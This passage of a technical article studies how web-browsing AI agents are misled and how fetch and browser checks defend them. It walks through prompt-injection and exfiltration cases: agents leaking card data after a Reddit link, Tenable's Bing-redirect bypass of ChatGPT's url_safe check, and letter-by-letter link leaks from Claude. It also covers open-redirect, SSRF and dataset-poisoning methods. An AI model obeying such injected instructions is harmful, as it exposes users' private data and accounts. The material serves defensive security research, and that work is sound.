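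Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that operated a computer through its screen, gave up the card data in all 10 trials that started from the Reddit post. When the researchers gave it the website's address directly, it refused in all 10. In the Reddit trials, the agent followed an ordinary link in the post and was not redirected by Reddit's server. In similar trials that began on Reddit, it downloaded and ran an untrusted file 10 times out of 10 and sent phishing emails from the user's account 10 times out of 10.

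Li and colleagues concluded that agents implicitly trust established platforms. That may be right, but the experiment changed two things at once. The Reddit post supplied both a trusted domain and an instruction to go to the site, while the direct link came with neither. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have separated the two explanations. The result does show that an agent that refuses an address when given it directly may still visit it later in a task.

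Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) reports a similar split for email phishing. The security company gave an agent built on OpenClaw a Gmail inbox filled with invented business documents and passwords, and tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One set of instructions covered only productivity, while a stricter set also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders.

| Email to the agent | Productivity instructions only | With phishing warnings |
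|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, urgently needs login details | Sent them | Sent them |
| A colleague working from home needs the customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| A link offers a $100 gift card | Opened it and entered made-up details, then recognised the scam | Refused |
| A fake timesheet app asks for access through a real Google login page | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access |

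The agent handled suspicious links much better than false identities. In the timesheet case, it extracted the address Google would have sent the user to after login, visited it separately and recognised it as suspicious. This approach suits open redirects because the link contains the destination, but it doesn't work for short links, which don't contain it.

Varonis gave the agent only partial credit for the last two cases. An agent that opens a phishing page, even just to inspect it, reveals to the attacker that the link works and lets them send it any text they like. The company reported one outcome per scenario and no success rates, so the test is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

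### Pages that treat agents differently

Cloaking is more useful to an attacker when the visitor is an agent. A person who clicks a cloaked search result sees the page it leads to, but an agent's user usually sees only the agent's answer. A site could show people a correct warranty page and show agents a version of the page with a different phone number. A user who opened the link to check would find nothing wrong.

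Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites treat agents differently. In October 2026, they visited 4,705 of the most popular sites with programs that differed only in their User-Agent string. Compared with the program identified as Chrome, the one identified as ChatGPT-User got the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on about 5% and a refusal on 21%.

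Most of the refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real fetch tool, which connects from addresses that the company publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it. Most of the altered pages were not a response to AI names either. An unknown research bot also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so AI names accounted for at most 1.7 percentage points.

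Text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers turned up on only four sites. Three offered notes for AI systems reading their documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, while ordinary browsers and a program labelled as Googlebot got the page without it.

Deliberate deception of agents was therefore rare on popular sites that month. The sample is weak evidence about sites that attackers run, which have more reason to cloak and are unlikely to be among the most visited.

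An agent's software can look for cloaking by fetching a page twice, once under its own name and once as an ordinary browser. A simple comparison raises many false alarms because advertisements, headlines and timestamps change between visits. Chen and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites. They reduced this to 0.9% by fetching each page several times as a browser and measuring how much it changed between those visits. Their method still found 97% of the differences they had planted in test pages. It compares only text, so it would miss a phone number changed inside an image.

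## Checking an address before a fetch tool opens it

The simplest check is a domain allow-list that the tool applies to each address it is asked to open. Suppose the list for the camera owner's agent contains search.example and maker.example. The agent asks for search.example/click, and the tool finds search.example on the list and sends the request. Three redirects later, the agent is reading maker-help.example, which is not on the list. Removing search.example from the list doesn't solve this, because an attacker can give the agent the maker's open redirect directly, and that link starts at maker.example, which is still on the list.

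A list that the tool enforces on every connection is much stronger. To steal data through an agent, an attacker usually needs it to contact a server the attacker controls. In its guide *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, the AI security company PromptArmor expects the theft to fail if the agent can't reach that server. It also warns that data can leak through domains that many organisations put on their lists.

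### How Bing's links got past ChatGPT's check

OpenAI added a link check called url_safe to ChatGPT in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. It examined links and images before ChatGPT displayed them. Images mattered most because the user's app loads them without a click, and the request sends any data in the image's address to the server.

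In *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, the security company Imperva worked out some of the rules of ChatGPT's address check by experiment. The check accepted a bare domain with no path, but generally rejected subdomains the user had not mentioned, probably because a subdomain can carry data. For openai.com, it accepted any subdomain, path and parameters. Imperva pointed out that an open redirect on such a domain could defeat the check.

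*HackedGPT*, published in November 2025 by another security company, Tenable, reports that ChatGPT's url_safe check accepted every bing.com address. Bing wraps each search result's link in a bing.com address that redirects to the site, so any site Bing has indexed, even one an attacker built last week, can be reached through a bing.com address. Tenable's formal advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service".

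The check relied on links at a reputable domain leading to that domain's own content. But Microsoft designed Bing's wrapper to send people to other companies' sites, and it was working as intended.

Bing's links are less flexible than the maker's forwarding page because nobody can add data to an existing link or change its destination. The researchers got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. The order in which ChatGPT loaded the links then spelled out the stolen text.

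The researchers also had to get past a second defence, in which ChatGPT passed browsing to a separate model that had no access to the user's saved information. Their hidden text made that model end its answer with further instructions, which ChatGPT later read as part of its own conversation and followed.

Tenable sent its report to OpenAI on December 10, 2024. It asked for an update several times, the last in March 2025, but its advisory listed no fix. In November 2025, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven weaknesses it had found, but that several still affected GPT-5. Neither document shows whether OpenAI closed the Bing route. According to Embrace The Red, a stronger version of url_safe dates from about August 2025.

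### Reading the host name correctly

An allow-list can also fail without a redirect if the software checks the host name incorrectly. Claude Code's fetch tool, WebFetch, has a built-in list of documentation sites that it may open without asking the user. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether the host name began with a trusted name. An attacker who owned example.com could therefore have used modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, and Claude Code would have opened it without the user's consent.

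Checking only whether the host ends in the listed domain would also be wrong, because badexample.com ends in example.com. A correct test accepts a host if it equals the listed domain or ends in a dot followed by that domain.

The browser-use library, which lets an agent control a web browser, misread a different part of the address, the optional user name before an @ sign. For example, `https://maker.example@maker-help.example/` leads to maker-help.example. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that versions before 0.1.45 mishandled the user name when checking addresses against the list of allowed domains. CIRCL's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), Luxembourg's copy of the project's own advisory, warns that attackers could bypass the whole list and probe services on internal networks.

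Developers can avoid most errors of this kind by parsing the address once and using the result for both the check and the connection.

A fetch may be unsafe even when the tool reads the host name correctly. WebFetch's built-in list of trusted hosts used to include huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models and the site counts downloads of each file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes how an attacker could use injected text to make Claude Code fetch particular files from the attacker's own pages on the site, so that the pattern of downloads encoded stolen data. Checking redirects would not have helped, because every request would go to a trusted host. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

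A domain where strangers can publish is a poor entry for an allow-list. Anthropic's fetch tool for developers accepts paths as well as domains in its allow-list, so an operator can allow one section of a shared site instead of all of it.

### OpenAI's exact-address check

OpenAI's newer check asks whether the complete address was already public, not whether the site is reputable. OpenAI described it in January 2026:

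1. A crawler visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

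According to Embrace The Red's summary of OpenAI's technical paper on the check, the crawler's index is OpenAI's own, not Bing's. On the blog's reading, once a user types an address, ChatGPT also accepts it for the rest of that chat.

The check works because an address that was public independently of a conversation is very unlikely to contain a secret from it. If injected text tells the agent to add the user's email address to the maker's forwarding link, the result is a new address that the crawler has never seen. (Chrome uses a related check for its own agent.)

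OpenAI claims only that this check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address, not that the page is trustworthy or free of injected instructions. The false warranty page would pass as soon as the crawler recorded it, and the crawler has probably already recorded it if a search engine lists it.

Some data can still leak through the agent's choice of address. If an attacker has N recorded addresses and can see which one the agent opens, each request reveals up to log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits, and a ten-character password takes ten requests. With 1,296 addresses, one for each pair of characters, the same password takes five. Embrace The Red notes that a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this kind of leak.

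The blog suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or saving each response for a few minutes so that a repeat request doesn't reach the server. An attacker could then no longer reuse one address for every "e" in a message. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker with enough pages could use a different set of them for each position in the text.

OpenAI doesn't state in its post whether the new check runs again after each redirect. The first check probably provides most of the protection against leaks through the address, because a redirecting server can only pass on information it has, and a request for a public address from a tool without cookies reveals little about the user. An agentic browser is riskier because a site that recognises the user's cookie could put their name or a login code into the next address.

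Checking only the first address provides almost no assurance about the page's content. The crawler may have recorded short.example/a7Q when it led to the real warranty, and the link's owner may have changed the destination since.

The check will also block some harmless pages. A new article may not be in the index yet, and a parcel-tracking page made for one customer probably never will be. In each case, the agent has to warn the user or look for another source. OpenAI criticises strict allow-lists because frequent warnings teach people to click through them, but its own check has the same problem if the index misses too many pages.

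### Opening only addresses the agent has been given

Anthropic's fetch tool for developers checks addresses against the conversation rather than a web index. According to the documentation for its February 2026 version, Claude can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. The tool rejects addresses that Claude composes itself and any address longer than 250 characters.

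Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considered the ban on composed addresses the most valuable part. Attackers often instruct the model to attach private data to an address they control, and the tool blocks that request even if the model is fooled.

The rule had a gap because it accepted links from pages that the tool had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in the Claude chat app. Paul built a site that offered one link for each letter and told Claude to identify its user by following the links letter by letter. Each page led to another set of links, so Claude could spell out a word without composing an address. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site used cloaking to show these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

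Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

An index like OpenAI's would have blocked this version of the attack, because pages that Paul's server created on request would not have been in the index. An attacker would need more than 140 trillion indexed addresses to have a separate page for every possible ten-letter name. But the attacker could instead use 26 fixed addresses, one for each letter, and have the agent open them in the order that spells the name, so an index mainly forces the attacker to prepare in advance. Limiting the number of fetches reduces the leak under either design. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this, but the documentation for that version gives no default limit.

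Anthropic's fix makes research slower. If a search finds the maker's support page but not the warranty page linked from it, the agent can't follow the link. It has to search again, which may not find the warranty page either, or ask the user for the address.

The rule also does not limit where an allowed address leads. The search engine's link in the camera example came from a search result, so the rule allows it.

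### Stopping at a redirect or checking every hop

Anthropic's *Tools reference* explains that Claude Code's WebFetch tool stops at a redirect to a different host, so the model needs a second call to continue, and that call goes through the permission rules again. In Manual mode, the tool asks the user before opening a domain that no rule or built-in list covers. The user can approve one fetch or save a rule for that domain. Approving search.example does not approve a redirect from it to maker-help.example.

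For the camera's redirect chain, this could mean the user answers four questions before the agent reads any of the warranty. The last question would show the right host, but the user would still have to know that maker-help.example doesn't belong to the maker. On several of Anthropic's subscription plans, sessions start in auto mode, where a classifier handles most of these questions instead of the user.

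The fetch tool in Docker's agent software lets an operator set a list of allowed or blocked domains, according to its documentation page, *Fetch Tool*. The tool checks every redirect target against that list and rejects forbidden ones before reading any data from them. Without a list, it follows redirects to any public site.

When a redirect leads to another host, the tool also removes every header that the operator added. Docker notes that the library it uses removes only a few, such as Authorization and Cookie, so an access key in a header with another name would otherwise reach the new host.

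Checking every hop can block a link even when its destination is allowed. Suppose the list contains only maker.example and its subdomains, and a short.example link leads to the real warranty at help.maker.example. The tool refuses the link because short.example isn't listed, and the model can't work out the destination from the short code. Adding short.example to the list would be fairly safe here, because the tool would still check the next host. If the tool checked only the first address, the same entry would let the agent reach any site that a short link pointed to.

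The designs differ most clearly in how they handle the maker's open redirect. The table below assumes that any allow-list contains only maker.example and that the user or classifier approves the first request.

| Check | The maker's link, pointing to the look-alike | The same link after the model adds the user's email address to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list on the first address | The agent reads the look-alike's page | Both sites receive the email address |
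| OpenAI's exact-address check | The first request goes out if the crawler has recorded the link | The software blocks it or warns the user |
| Anthropic's ban on composed addresses | The first request goes out if the link came from the user or a search | The tool refuses |
| Claude Code's stop at a new host | The model receives the look-alike's address and must decide whether to open it | The maker receives the email address; the look-alike does so only after a second call |
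| Docker's allow-list at every hop | The tool refuses the look-alike | The maker receives the email address; the look-alike does not |

The second and third checks control what an address may contain, and the last two control where it may lead. A developer can combine the two kinds, but users will then see more blocked pages.

### Redirects into internal networks

A redirect can also send a fetch tool to a machine that the attacker can't reach directly. The tool often runs inside a company's network or on a rented cloud server, where it can open addresses that are closed to the public. For example, 127.0.0.1 is the computer the tool runs on, and addresses whose first number is 10 belong to private networks. At 169.254.169.254, many cloud servers can look up information about themselves, sometimes including access keys. If maker-help.example redirected the agent there, an unprotected tool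 would fetch the internal page and pass its text to the model. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

Checking the host name can't prevent this, because a domain's owner decides which network address the name points to. The owner of maker-help.example could point it at a machine on the company's private network. The owner could also use DNS rebinding, which means supplying a public address when the tool checks and a private one when it connects.

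Docker's tool counters both by checking the numerical address as it connects. By default, it refuses to connect to private and other non-public addresses, even if the host name is on the allow-list. Each redirect to a new host needs a new connection, so the check covers the whole chain.

The domain list is weaker here because it only compares text. Docker warns that the list doesn't match a network address written in an unusual form, such as a single decimal number. An operator who relied on the list to keep the agent away from 169.254.169.254 would also have to add the other ways of writing that address.

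The connection check has one exception. When Docker's desktop program is running, it can route some requests through its own proxy, which chooses the connection itself. For tools with this protection, Docker uses the proxy only for its own domains.

The default also blocks legitimate work, such as reading a company's internal handbook. An operator can turn the protection off, but this exposes every internal address, so Docker strongly recommends adding an allow-list of the few hosts the agent needs.

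### Link previews

An agent can leak data through a link that it never opens. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram request a linked page as soon as the link appears in a chat, to show its title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes an attack in which injected text makes the agent write a link to the attacker's site with the user's data in the URL. The preview request then sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking the link. The agent's fetch tool doesn't make that request, so none of its checks apply.

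PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was vulnerable through Telegram with its default settings, and recommended turning link previews off in OpenClaw's configuration. Apps can also disable previews for the messages they post to Slack, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger advised (reported in Willison, 2024).

Turning off previews is a small loss for most users. A developer who wants to keep them could run every outgoing link through the same check as a fetch, as OpenAI did with url_safe. This protects users only if every version of the product runs the check. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI at one point left it out of ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

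## Checking an agent's navigation at every hop inside the browser

A fetch tool can check every redirect because it sends every request itself. In an agentic browser, the model mostly clicks and types, and the browser sends whatever requests follow, with the user's cookies attached. Blocking the model's command to open an address does not by itself keep the agent off a site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that an agent barred from navigating directly to the forum Hacker News could search for it on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

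A check on the browser's requests covers both routes. Google built one into Chrome, and Meng and colleagues built a stricter one as a browser extension.

### Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's agent, auto browse, uses Google's Gemini models to carry out tasks on websites. In December 2025, shortly before auto browse launched, Google announced Agent Origin Sets, which limit the origins the agent can use during a task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins. The agent may take in content from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set.

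In the camera task, search.example would have to be read-writable because the agent clicks a result there, but the warranty page could be read-only. Chrome would withhold content from all other origins, including advertisements in embedded frames. Even if injected text took over the agent, the agent couldn't read the user's webmail unless the task involved webmail.

A read-only origin can still receive data through the address the agent requests. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much like OpenAI's exact-address check. This rule would probably not apply to the camera link, because the agent clicked the link rather than writing it.

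A gating function decides which origins are relevant enough to join the sets, and Chrome does not expose it to page content. For navigation, the gating function is a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that reviews the actions the main model proposes. The critic sees only metadata about an action and either approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the main model must make a new plan, and after several rejections it can return control to the user. The critic also reviews a new origin when a page navigates there on its own.

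Text on a page can't give the critic instructions directly, but the attacker chooses the domain name that the critic judges. Kong and colleagues' tests suggest that this is a real weakness, since reassuring words in an address helped to mislead every model tested.

Google's first version was simpler than this design. According to Parker, it tracked only the read-writable set, and Google planned to adjust the checks to reduce "unnecessary friction". Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of auto browse on January 28, 2026. In August, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) again described the critic and a limit to relevant origins, but didn't mention a separate read-only set. Chrome's public code keeps a different pair of lists, one of origins the agent may navigate to and one of origins Chrome has asked the user about. The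 read-only set may therefore not have shipped.

### What the browser compares

Most of Chrome's code is public in the open-source Chromium project, so readers can see how the browser applies these limits. The check runs in a navigation throttle, which is code that can pause or stop a page while it loads. Chromium calls a throttle at three main points: before the first request, whenever a server redirect arrives, and when the response headers arrive. In Chromium's throttle for agents, one function handles both the first request and the redirects, so a redirect should go through the same tests as a direct link.

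For each navigation, the gating code in Chromium (2025) takes the address of the page now loaded in the tab and the address that the browser is about to request. It reaches one of four decisions, in this order:

1. If an organisation's policy for its own copies of Chrome explicitly allows or blocks the destination, the code follows that policy.
2. If the two addresses match an entry on Chrome's own allow-list or block-list, the code follows the list.
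3. If neither applies and the addresses have the same origin, the navigation goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the browser pauses the navigation for a further check.

The further check first compares the destination with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. If the destination is on that list, Chrome asks the user for approval, unless the user has already approved that origin during the task. If the destination isn't sensitive and its origin is already on the task's list of allowed origins, Chrome opens it.

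That leaves new origins that aren't sensitive. Most redirects in a chain like the camera's would lead to these. The code can let them through, check them with Google's server, or prompt the user. Chromium lets them through by default because confirmation of new origins is off. The relevance check on redirects in the published design depends on that setting being on. Google can override the defaults in experiments, so a particular user's settings may differ.

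The setting covers navigations that start in the browser, such as clicks and redirects. When the main model proposes an address, Google can run the critic before the instruction reaches the browser, and the instruction can then add that address's origin to the allowed list.

### The camera link, hop by hop

Suppose none of the four hosts is on a list, and the agent has just clicked the result on search.example. The browser would make these decisions:

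| Request to | First decision | With the default settings | With confirmation by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| search.example/click | Same origin | Opens | Opens |
| short.example/a7Q | Further check | Opens | Server judges `https://short.example` |
| maker.example/go | Further check | Opens | Server judges `https://maker.example` |
| maker-help.example/warranty | Further check | Opens | Server judges `https://maker-help.example` |

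If the server rejected the last origin, the look-alike would receive nothing, but the other three hosts would already have received their requests, including any login cookie for maker.example.

When the browser asks the server, it sends the task's identifier and the destination's origin, without the path or the earlier hops. This protects the user's privacy and keeps text in the path from influencing the decision. It also gives the server little basis for judging a link shortener, because `https://short.example` is equally relevant to every task.

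In all four rows, the browser compares the destination with search.example. The search results stay loaded in the tab until the landing page replaces them, so the host that sent a redirect is never the source in the comparison. By contrast, a Chromium throttle for isolated web apps, a kind of packaged application, updates the source at every redirect, so each destination becomes the source for the next comparison.

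The choice affects Chrome's static lists because each entry in Chromium pairs a source with a destination. An entry that blocked navigation from maker.example to maker-help.example would not match here, even though the maker's server sent the redirect, but an entry that blocked navigation to maker-help.example from any source would match.

Checking each hop can also miss a stranger's influence when a redirect chain returns to the site where it started. Suppose the agent is reading the maker's forum, and a commenter's short link redirects back to an account page at maker.example. The browser checks short.example as a new origin, but it counts the second hop as same-origin, although a stranger chose the address. Browsers had the same problem with SameSite cookies.

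### What an approval covers

Chromium stores each approval under the destination's own origin. Approving a link shortener such as short.example therefore lets the agent open other links on short.example, but Chromium still checks each new site they lead to. The same applies to the maker's open redirect. With the default settings, this matters mostly for sensitive sites, since other new origins open anyway.

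An approval covers everything at the approved origin for the rest of the task, which is a weakness on sites where strangers can publish. Chromium has an option, off by default, to judge new destinations by site instead of by origin. This would reduce the number of approval requests but let one approval cover every subdomain. Sensitive destinations would still need approval by origin.

The throttle also catches redirects made by pages, because each one starts a new navigation. If maker.example/go redirected with a script, the throttle would check the navigation to the look-alike with maker.example as the source. A script redirect therefore gives the browser a more accurate source than a server redirect does. Throttles don't run when a page changes its address without loading a new document, but such a change can't alter the origin.

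Some pages redirect after a delay, so a different site might load in the tab after an agent decides to press a button but before it does so. Chromium checks the tab again before such an action and compares its origin with the one it approved. If the origins differ, the action fails.

W3C's draft lets browser makers decide what to record as the initiator when an agent opens an address. By default, Chromium's code gives requests from the agent's navigation tool an opaque initiator, an origin that matches no other. Websites should then receive these requests as cross-site rather than as the user's direct intent, and the browser should withhold cookies marked Strict.

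### Denying every site the task doesn't need

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, begins by blocking everything. Before the agent starts, a language model processes the user's request and predicts which sites the task needs. For each site, it selects the fewest ready-made permissions that will suffice, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing one order under $50. The model is given the request and the descriptions of the permissions but no web pages, so text injected into a page can't influence it. The user confirms the result, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

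The extension then intercepts every HTTP request from the agent's browser session and checks whether the permissions allow it. This requires a way to tell what action each request performs, so Meng and colleagues propose that every website publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches requests to actions. For example, a POST request to a particular GitLab address adds an SSH key, which would give its holder access to the user's code.

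ceLLMate does not treat redirected requests specially. Each new request in a chain gets the same lookup as a direct one, and the answer doesn't depend on which server or page caused it. Meng and colleagues had redirects in mind. In one attack they consider, a hostile site sends the agent to a service where the user is logged in, such as Gmail, and then makes it delete an email. ceLLMate blocks this because Gmail isn't part of the task.

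Suppose the user asks for the camera's warranty terms from maker.example and names search.example as the place to look. If search.example permits clicks on its results, the first request goes out, but the extension stops the redirect to short.example. If the agent starts at the maker's forwarding page instead, the extension stops it before it reaches maker-help.example. The maker could also list its forwarding page in the sitemap as a separate action, so that ordinary reading permissions would not cover it.

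Like Docker's allow-list, ceLLMate blocks a short link to the real warranty. It also refuses requests that don't name a site, so a user who just asks for "the warranty terms of my camera" gets nothing. If the user mistakenly names maker-help.example, ceLLMate allows that site.

ceLLMate controls what an agent can do within an allowed site much more finely than Chrome does. For example, it can let an agent comment on a GitLab issue while preventing it from adding a key. Once Chrome has allowed GitLab for a task, every GitLab address passes the origin check, although Chrome still tries to pause before consequential actions.

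To test this, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that simulated a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, each attempting a different attack, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12 when the agent was permitted only to read and write issues. Every attack needed an action outside those permissions, so the test shows that enforcement works but doesn't cover attacks that use permitted actions. An agent could still post private data in a comment, because ceLLMate doesn't track where the text came from. It also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

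### Friction and coverage

Checking inside the browser adds a modest delay. In Meng and colleagues' test, 11 page loads on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). An agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model. Asking a server about each new origin, as Chrome can, would add a network request per hop, and Chromium's guidance to developers is to avoid pausing navigations unless there is no other option.

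Wrong refusals are probably the larger cost. ceLLMate depends on choosing the right sites and permissions at the start, and the three models tested usually did:

| What the model had to choose | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site, when the request named one | 205 of 205 | 205 of 205 | 191 of 205 |
| Permissions on shopping sites | 148 of 149 | 145 of 149 | 144 of 149 |
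| Permissions on travel sites | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 34 of 36 |

GPT-5.1's errors with a single site were mostly omissions, which would have kept the agent off the site it needed. When the request named no site, models sometimes guessed one from a brand name. For example, they often chose sony.com when a request mentioned only the product page of a Sony television. That guess might help the user, but Meng and colleagues count it as an error because the user never granted access.

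These tests measured how well a model interprets a request, not how often legitimate links pass through hosts outside the permissions, which is where a strict check would cause the most trouble for redirects. Parker gives no rejection rates for Chrome's critic either, but Chromium has a trial mode for collecting them. In this mode, the browser queries the server about a new origin and records the response, but opens the page regardless.

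Errors also add up along a chain. If a relevance check wrongly refused one legitimate origin in 20, a link through three new origins would fail about 14% of the time. A browser could reduce this by checking for sensitive sites at every hop but judging relevance only when the landing page's response arrives. The relevance check would then skip shorteners, since the model never reads anything from them. The landing host would already have received a request, but the browser could still discard the page before passing it to the model.

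A relevant site can still be dishonest, and changing when the check runs does not solve this problem. An attacker targeting people looking for a camera warranty picks a domain name that fits the task, such as maker-help.example. The critic could easily approve that site and reject short.example, which is harmless in itself. Google designed the origin limits to keep a hijacked agent away from unrelated accounts. Relevance is a sensible test for that purpose, but it is unlikely to expose a false warranty.

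Chromium has a separate check for look-alike names. Its tests for the agent's site policy use two imitations of Google, google.com.example.com and accounts-google.com. Chrome shows a full-page warning for the first but only a milder safety tip for the second. The camera maker's impostor is built like the second and imitates a name far less famous than Google's.

ceLLMate does better here if the user has named the maker's real domain, because it compares names exactly and the impostor's doesn't match. Chrome's best remaining protection is probably the confirmation it tries to get before a purchase or payment. If the false page asked for a repair fee, the user would have a chance to notice the wrong name in the address bar. A wrong phone number in the agent's answer would involve no payment, so that confirmation would never appear.

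## Telling an original from mirrors, archives and cited copies

Chrome and ceLLMate control whether an agent may open an address, but they can't verify that the text there is the camera maker's real warranty. If a library kept an exact copy of the warranty at library.example, an address check would show only that it didn't come from the maker. If someone broke into the maker's server and changed the phone number on help.maker.example, the address, origin and certificate would all still be correct.

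An address identifies who served a page when it was requested. To check whether a copy is faithful, the agent needs evidence about the content itself, such as a fingerprint of the correct text or the maker's signature on it.

### Canonical tags and similar text

A canonical tag is a line of HTML in which a page names another address as its preferred version. Search engines use it to decide which of several duplicates to list. The owner of maker-help.example could add a tag naming help.maker.example/warranty without the maker's consent or knowledge. A page on maker.example that listed library.example as an official mirror would be much better evidence, because the statement would come from the maker.

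Close similarity between two pages doesn't prove that one is a faithful copy of the other. A false warranty of 1,000 words that differs from the real one only in its phone number is 99.9% identical to it. Similarity also doesn't show which page is the copy. A web archive may hold an earlier capture of one page, but perhaps only because its crawler visited that page first.

Both clues can still help an agent find the original. If the tag names help.maker.example/warranty, the agent can open that page and compare the phone numbers, after which it no longer needs the copy.

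### Hashes and Subresource Integrity

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, and changing one digit of a phone number in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An agent that has the real warranty's hash from a trusted source can therefore accept a matching copy from any address, even maker-help.example.

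Getting the right hash is the hard part, because an intruder who replaces a file can also replace a hash published on the same server.

All major browsers can apply this idea to scripts and stylesheets through a feature called Subresource Integrity. MDN's *Subresource Integrity* explains that when a page loads a script from another company's server, the page's developer can put the script's expected hash in the tag that loads it. This protects the page if an attacker takes over that server. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes the aim as checking that a file arrived "without unexpected manipulation".

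Subresource Integrity uses a hash rather than a signature. The page's developer specifies the hash of one exact version of a file, so an attacker can't substitute an older one. But if someone discovers a flaw in that version, it keeps loading until the developer changes the hash.

Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity* describes a newer variant that checks a script's signature against a key named in the page, instead of checking a hash. The script's supplier can then release new versions without asking every customer to update a hash. An old version signed with the same key would also pass, unless something else limits its age. Chrome and Edge have supported this since autumn 2025, but Firefox and Safari don't.

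Neither variant covers ordinary links, so a search engine can't use them to specify what an agent should find in a result. Exact hashes would also fail on the many legitimate pages that change slightly with each visit.

### Content that changes behind a fixed address

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures how easily an attacker could change the content at web addresses that other people already trust. Many large image datasets for training AI models contain only image addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images again. If a domain in the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same address.

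At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent less than $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the 10 datasets studied. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, which lists 2.3 billion images, to 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

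People were still downloading these datasets, too. The researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (Their own servers returned only error pages.)

They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's intended wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

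However, most changes to the content at fixed addresses are not malicious. By August 2022, about nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its roughly 408 million images had changed. The comparison detected even small differences, so many of these changes may have been minor. Carlini and colleagues checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

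A hash mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A mismatch together with a new owner is more suspicious, and the researchers searched for that combination in a smaller dataset, CC3M. They found one domain, where a speculator was showing advertisements in place of the images. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but their owners had re-encoded the images and temporarily let the registration lapse.

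After the researchers reported the problem, six of the 10 datasets adopted the hash checks they recommended, and the most popular download tool added support for them. Three large datasets published later came without hashes. Hashes had also failed to help in the past because people used them badly. FaceScrub and PubFig supplied hashes, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them. One LAION release hashed the text of each address and caption, which does not protect against a changed image.

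An agent returning to the warranty page next month will be in the same position as someone downloading an old dataset. If its software saved a hash of the page on the first visit, it can at least tell whether the page has changed since it last answered the user.

### Signed packages and out-of-date mirrors

Linux distributions have long served trusted content from servers they don't control. They publish software as packages, which outside organisations copy to official mirrors. The distribution signs the files and the mirror has no signing key, so in principle a user doesn't need to trust the mirror.

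In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied 10 package managers, the programs that download and install software packages, and found that a hostile mirror could attack users of all of them. How much harm the mirror could do depended on which files the distribution signed. Package metadata lists each available package, its hash and the other packages it needs. Root metadata is one small file containing the hashes of those lists.

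| What the distribution signs | Package managers in 2008 | What a hostile mirror could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Install any program it liked |
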